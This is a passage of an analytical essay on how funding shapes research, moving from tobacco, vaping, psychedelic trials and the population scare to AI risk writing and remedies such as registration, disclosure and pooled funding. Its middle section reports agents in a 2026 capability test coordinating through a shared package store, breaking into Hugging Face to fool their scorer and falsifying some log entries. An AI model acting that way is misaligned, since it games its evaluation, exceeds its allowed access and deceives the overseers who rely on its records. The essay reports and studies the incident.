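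The evidence of selective reporting is better for Juul Labs, once the leading American e-cigarette company. According to *New image, same tactics*, an independent review of Juul's clinical trials found that the researchers had reported or properly declared only 46 percent of the outcomes they had specified in advance.

In 2017 Philip Morris International, which sells cigarettes outside the United States, promised about $1 billion over 12 years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Its first president, Derek Yach, had helped create the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, and he said the foundation's rules protected its independence. But the WHO told governments not to work with the foundation, and the deans of 17 American and Canadian schools of public health refused its money. The foundation stopped taking the company's money in 2023 and later changed its name.

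On the other side, former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg's foundation announced $160 million in 2019 to fight youth vaping, partly by seeking bans on flavoured e-cigarettes. Critics say groups with Bloomberg money exaggerate the danger and keep adult smokers from switching to vaping. They point to a 2019 outbreak of lung injuries, which campaigners cited in arguing against flavoured e-cigarettes. Investigators linked most cases to an additive in illicit cannabis vapes. In 2021, 15 past presidents of the main scientific society for nicotine research warned that concern about teenagers was drawing attention away from vaping's possible benefits for smokers.

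The campaign groups reply that more than a quarter of American high school students were vaping in 2019, that flavours attracted them, and that the industry had lied about nicotine before. Each side is right about a different group, since a teenager who has never smoked has nothing to gain from an e-cigarette. Cochrane's reviewers found from randomised trials that nicotine e-cigarettes helped more smokers quit than patches or gum did. That is evidence against campaigners who deny any benefit, but it doesn't show how many teenagers a flavour ban would protect.

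Judging research by its funding would have misled readers about one paper in this dispute. In 2019 Stanton Glantz, who had received the stolen tobacco documents in the 1990s, co-wrote a publicly funded paper linking e-cigarettes to heart attacks. Brad Rodu, a University of Louisville professor whose research had tobacco company support, pointed out that some of the heart attacks had happened before the patients started vaping. The journal asked for a new analysis, did not receive it in time and retracted the paper in 2020. Glantz blamed pressure from e-cigarette interests, but Rodu's objection was correct regardless of his funding. A researcher without industry money might have had less reason to look for the error.

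### What the drug cases share with AI risk writing

MAPS staff helped design the MDMA trials that MAPS paid for, train the therapists and write the papers. At Johns Hopkins a donor joined the research team, whereas NIDA and the Philip Morris foundation mostly influenced research by choosing what to fund. Donor-funded AI risk writing includes both arrangements. Open Philanthropy employees wrote several of the most influential estimates, but most grants go to outside groups, and there is no good evidence that donors rewrite those groups' reports.

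Researchers in the MDMA trials clearly shared their funder's hopes, and many AI safety researchers share their donors' fears. A therapist wants the drug to work, however, while a person who expects AI to kill everyone would presumably be relieved to be wrong. But that person may have built a career on the expectation, and may think understating the danger is worse than overstating it. These motives could lead to white hat bias, as hope could. A forecaster who leaves out a reassuring consideration because it seems irrelevant would be doing something similar to the trial staff who did not record euphoria.

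The largest difference is that MAPS needed the FDA's permission to turn MDMA into a legal medicine, and the FDA could refuse. MAPS therefore had to submit its data and let inspectors visit the trial sites. The training slides and the unreported events became known this way, after both trials had passed peer review at a leading journal. The FDA also has power over vaping products, but not over what Bloomberg's grantees or their opponents say about them, and no regulator decides how much cannabis research should be about harms.

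No outside body has comparable power over AI risk writing. A journal can reject a paper, but its authors can still publish it on their own website, which is how many of the best-known reports first appeared. Legislators can accept or reject the policies that AI risk writers propose without inspecting the evidence. Thorstad and the other outside reviewers of Carlsmith's report could criticise his numbers, but they could not make him change them or stop anyone from using them.

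## What can correct a funded literature before the harm has happened

The FDA could judge MDMA therapy because people had already taken the drug in trials, and researchers could answer the tobacco companies because smokers had already died. In 1951 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill asked British doctors about their smoking, and about 40,000 replied. By 1954, 36 of the men aged 35 or over had died of lung cancer, and all of them had smoked. An AI catastrophe is a forecast, so nobody can make a count like this until it is too late to be of use.

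The lack of deaths so far is weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and that engineers neglected warnings partly because of this record.

### Which parts of the argument can be tested

Researchers can test two early steps in the argument for AI risk on existing systems. They can measure how quickly abilities are growing by giving each new model the same tasks. To check whether systems deceive people or break the limits their makers set, they can compare a system's account of its work with a log of what it did. They can't test whether people could stop a far more capable system that resisted them, or whether failing to stop it would lead to extinction.

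Evidence about the early steps may therefore do little to bring two people's estimates of extinction risk closer together. Suppose both think there is a 50 percent chance that AI systems will persistently break the limits their makers set. If that happens, one puts the chance of extinction at 40 percent and the other at 1 percent, so their overall estimates are 20 percent and 0.5 percent. If an incident then convinces both that the systems do persistently break those limits, their estimates double to 40 percent and 1 percent, and one is still 40 times the other.

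### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran them as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, and tried to isolate them from the internet and from each other. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some may have been impossible. Agents working on these tasks often looked for other ways to pass.

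On 8 July, some of them began leaving each other messages in a shared store of software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

OpenAI then invited in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. In their written reasoning, the agents described the attack as outside their task. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified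 entries, always on a small scale.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, argued that training AI systems on long tasks would give them goals tied to success, which they might pursue in ways nobody intended. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls the attack a "textbook-perfect example" of this. He was judging his own prediction, but OpenAI's account of the training supports him. Earlier versions of the model had sometimes earned rewards by cheating, and attempts to probe its surroundings became more common during one training run.

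The attack also tested a prediction the sceptics had made. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the view of it as "a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity". According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they also hold that AI's risks arise when people deploy a system, not while they develop it. The attack is evidence against this claim, because the model that did most of the damage was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. They could reply that running thousands of agents with a route to the internet is already a kind of deployment.

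Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, gives an explanation that suits them better. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she blames the company for neglecting "very basic engineering practices" and says that talk of autonomous machines lets it avoid responsibility. OpenAI's own timeline supports her criticism of the engineering. On 5 July the company found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the software store. It made some repairs and restarted the tests two days later. But poor security doesn't explain why, once the agents got out, hundreds of them continued after identifying the attack as out of bounds.

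Both reports come from people with a stake in how readers interpret the attack. OpenAI sells AI systems, so it had reason to play the attack down. Ajeya Cotra wrote one of Open Philanthropy's most influential forecasts, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood, which depends heavily on funding from Coefficient Giving. Both researchers come from a field that had warned of such behaviour. The two reports still agree on most of the facts, which makes those facts more credible than either report could alone.

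The two accounts seem to disagree about the falsified records. OpenAI says no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, while Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in transcripts OpenAI had given them. The two statements may refer to different logs, but outsiders can't check, because OpenAI holds them all. Wijk and colleagues also had far more material than three people could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

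OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario". It reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. Even a hundredfold fall would leave seven attackers out of 700, and it took only one agent to set up the main message board that the others joined. Confirming OpenAI's claims was not part of Wijk and colleagues' task. The agreed questions also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

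Marginal Revolution's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the attack a very serious breach but also "error-correcting", because people detected, contained and disclosed it. This is some evidence that people can regain control, but it is limited because the agents were mostly trying to fool a scorer rather than hide from people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes exercises from 2025 in which AI companies' monitoring lagged behind their models, and OpenAI's delay fits that result.

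80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Open Philanthropy has long funded, claims in *'Warning shots' for AI* that once-theoretical arguments are "now being borne out by reality". That is fair for the arguments about systems exceeding their instructions, but the attack is much weaker evidence for the charity's further claim that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years.

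### Earlier alarms

Sceptics often compare AI risk writing to alarms that came to nothing. In a 2013 study for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had called false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the warning and later evidence showed that it hadn't needed to. Four qualified: the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, the rules on saccharin and on food irradiation, and the response to a corn disease. In most of the others, the danger was real, scientists had not settled the question, or no government had acted.

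Four of the 88 accusations of false alarm held up, or 4.5 percent. This figure doesn't measure how often warnings are false, because the 88 cases leave out every warning that nobody disputed. Under Hansen and Tickner's rule, an alarm that all governments ignored also can't count as false, however wrong it was. The agency that published the report had a view to defend, since the report also argued that governments had often acted too late. No such record could include a correct warning of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it.

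The population alarm of the 1950s to 1970s is a closer match for AI risk writing, because wealthy donors with strong convictions paid for much of it. John D. Rockefeller 3rd founded the Population Council in 1952 to support research and birth control programmes. Hugh Moore, who made his fortune from Dixie paper cups, used his fund to distribute a 1954 pamphlet, *The Population Bomb*, and later paid for newspaper advertisements. The biologist Paul Ehrlich borrowed the title for his 1968 bestseller, in which he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did.

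The measurable part of the argument was right. In 1958 the United Nations projected about 6.3 billion people for the year 2000, and the actual number was about 6.1 billion. The mistake was to conclude that population growth would lead to mass starvation. Famines in the 1970s probably killed several million people in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere, but world food production grew faster than population. The Rockefeller and Ford foundations, which paid for much of the population movement, had also paid for the crop research that made this increase in food production possible.

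Ehrlich had given a date, so readers could see that he was wrong. Censuses and surveys showed that birth rates were falling in many countries. The economist Simon Kuznets had already found no clear link between faster population growth and slower economic growth. In 1974 Rockefeller himself called for a thorough reappraisal of the movement's approach. In 1986 the National Research Council judged the economic harm from population growth to be much milder than an earlier National Academy of Sciences report had.

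By then the alarm had itself caused harm. The Indian government sterilised about 8 million people in 1976 and 1977, many of them under pressure, after years of encouragement from foreign donors and lenders. Ehrlich never accepted the correction, and wrote in 2009 that his book had been too optimistic.

### Registering tests and forecasts

Ehrlich's forecast was easy to check because it had a date, and medical researchers have gone further by committing to a main outcome before they see any results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8 percent) did. Around 2000, researchers began to register trials in a public database,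 where they had to name the main outcome in advance. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a benefit on some other outcome, which researchers might have presented as the main result if they had not registered the trial.

Registration may not explain the whole drop. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and researchers may have found the most effective drugs first. Trials with industry co-sponsors were no more likely than the others to report a benefit, so if registration did remove a bias, researchers without company money shared it. Registration could therefore help with research by people who fear AI as well as people who sell it.

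A register for AI risk research would list each safety test before anyone ran it, along with the system, the number of runs and the results that would count as alarming or reassuring. Forecasters could also register dated predictions for the next few years. A company could get around the register by trying tests privately and registering only those its model had passed, and a campaigner could register only those a model had failed. Registration also can't help anyone check a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 in time to act on it.

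### Telling readers who paid

Disclosure is cheaper, and the philosophers' open letter asks for it, but readers don't seem to make good use of it. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers paid more for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers didn't know about this incentive and about $24 when they did. Disclosure made the guessers discount the advice more, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18.

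Doctors discount company-funded research, but not very selectively. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors trusted a trial less if a company had funded it, whether the trial was rigorous or weak. In a randomised trial at the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, peer reviewers who saw authors' disclosure forms gave papers about the same scores as reviewers who didn't.

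A useful disclosure in AI risk writing would tell readers what the funder could change. Wijk and colleagues come close. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They also say that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their judgment calls. This disclosure is unusually frank, but readers still can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher. Adrian Hernandez told the National Academies workshop that disclosure is only one of four parts of handling a conflict of interest, along with assessing it, managing it and enforcing the management plan.

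### Putting opponents in the same study

People who expect different results can also design a study together, which psychologists call adversarial collaboration. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, with Open Philanthropy's support, brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent.

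They also looked for questions whose answers would narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether evaluators would find, before 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow it by only about 5 percent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acquired other people's credentials and the use of outside machines, but that is only part of this test.

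The method is more promising for narrower disputes, such as whether a certain kind of training teaches AI systems to deceive. The two sides would need a referee as well as written predictions, since the Nutrition Science Initiative disputed a study design it had helped to choose. Two cautious teams could also choose a question whose answer would embarrass neither, which would defeat the purpose.

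### Pooled money and access to the evidence

At the same workshop, David Michaels recommended the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and carmakers. He argued that companies should pay for research on their products but not control it. The institute has shown that this can work. In the 1990s, industry groups disputed a Harvard study of about 8,000 people in six cities, which had found a death rate 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. The institute had an outside team reanalyse the data, partly with carmakers' money. The team's figure was 28 percent, which supported stricter rules.

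Such a fund is more credible when its funders have opposed interests. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund also pools money, but it comes from AI companies and from donors who mostly share a concern about the risks. A closer copy of the Health Effects Institute would take money from Coefficient Giving, Andreessen Horowitz and a government, and none of them would choose the researchers. It would fail if a funder could withdraw after an unwelcome result, so each would have to commit money for several years.

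The investigators at OpenAI took no fee but needed the company's permission to see its records, so pooled money would not have made them independent of it. METR had already urged companies to log such incidents and open the most serious to independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the forum version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the American agency that investigates air crashes, guaranteed by law if necessary.

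Even a compulsory log would depend on someone recognising what belongs in it. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, an alert led OpenAI's staff to discover agents using the software store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the tests did not need to stop.
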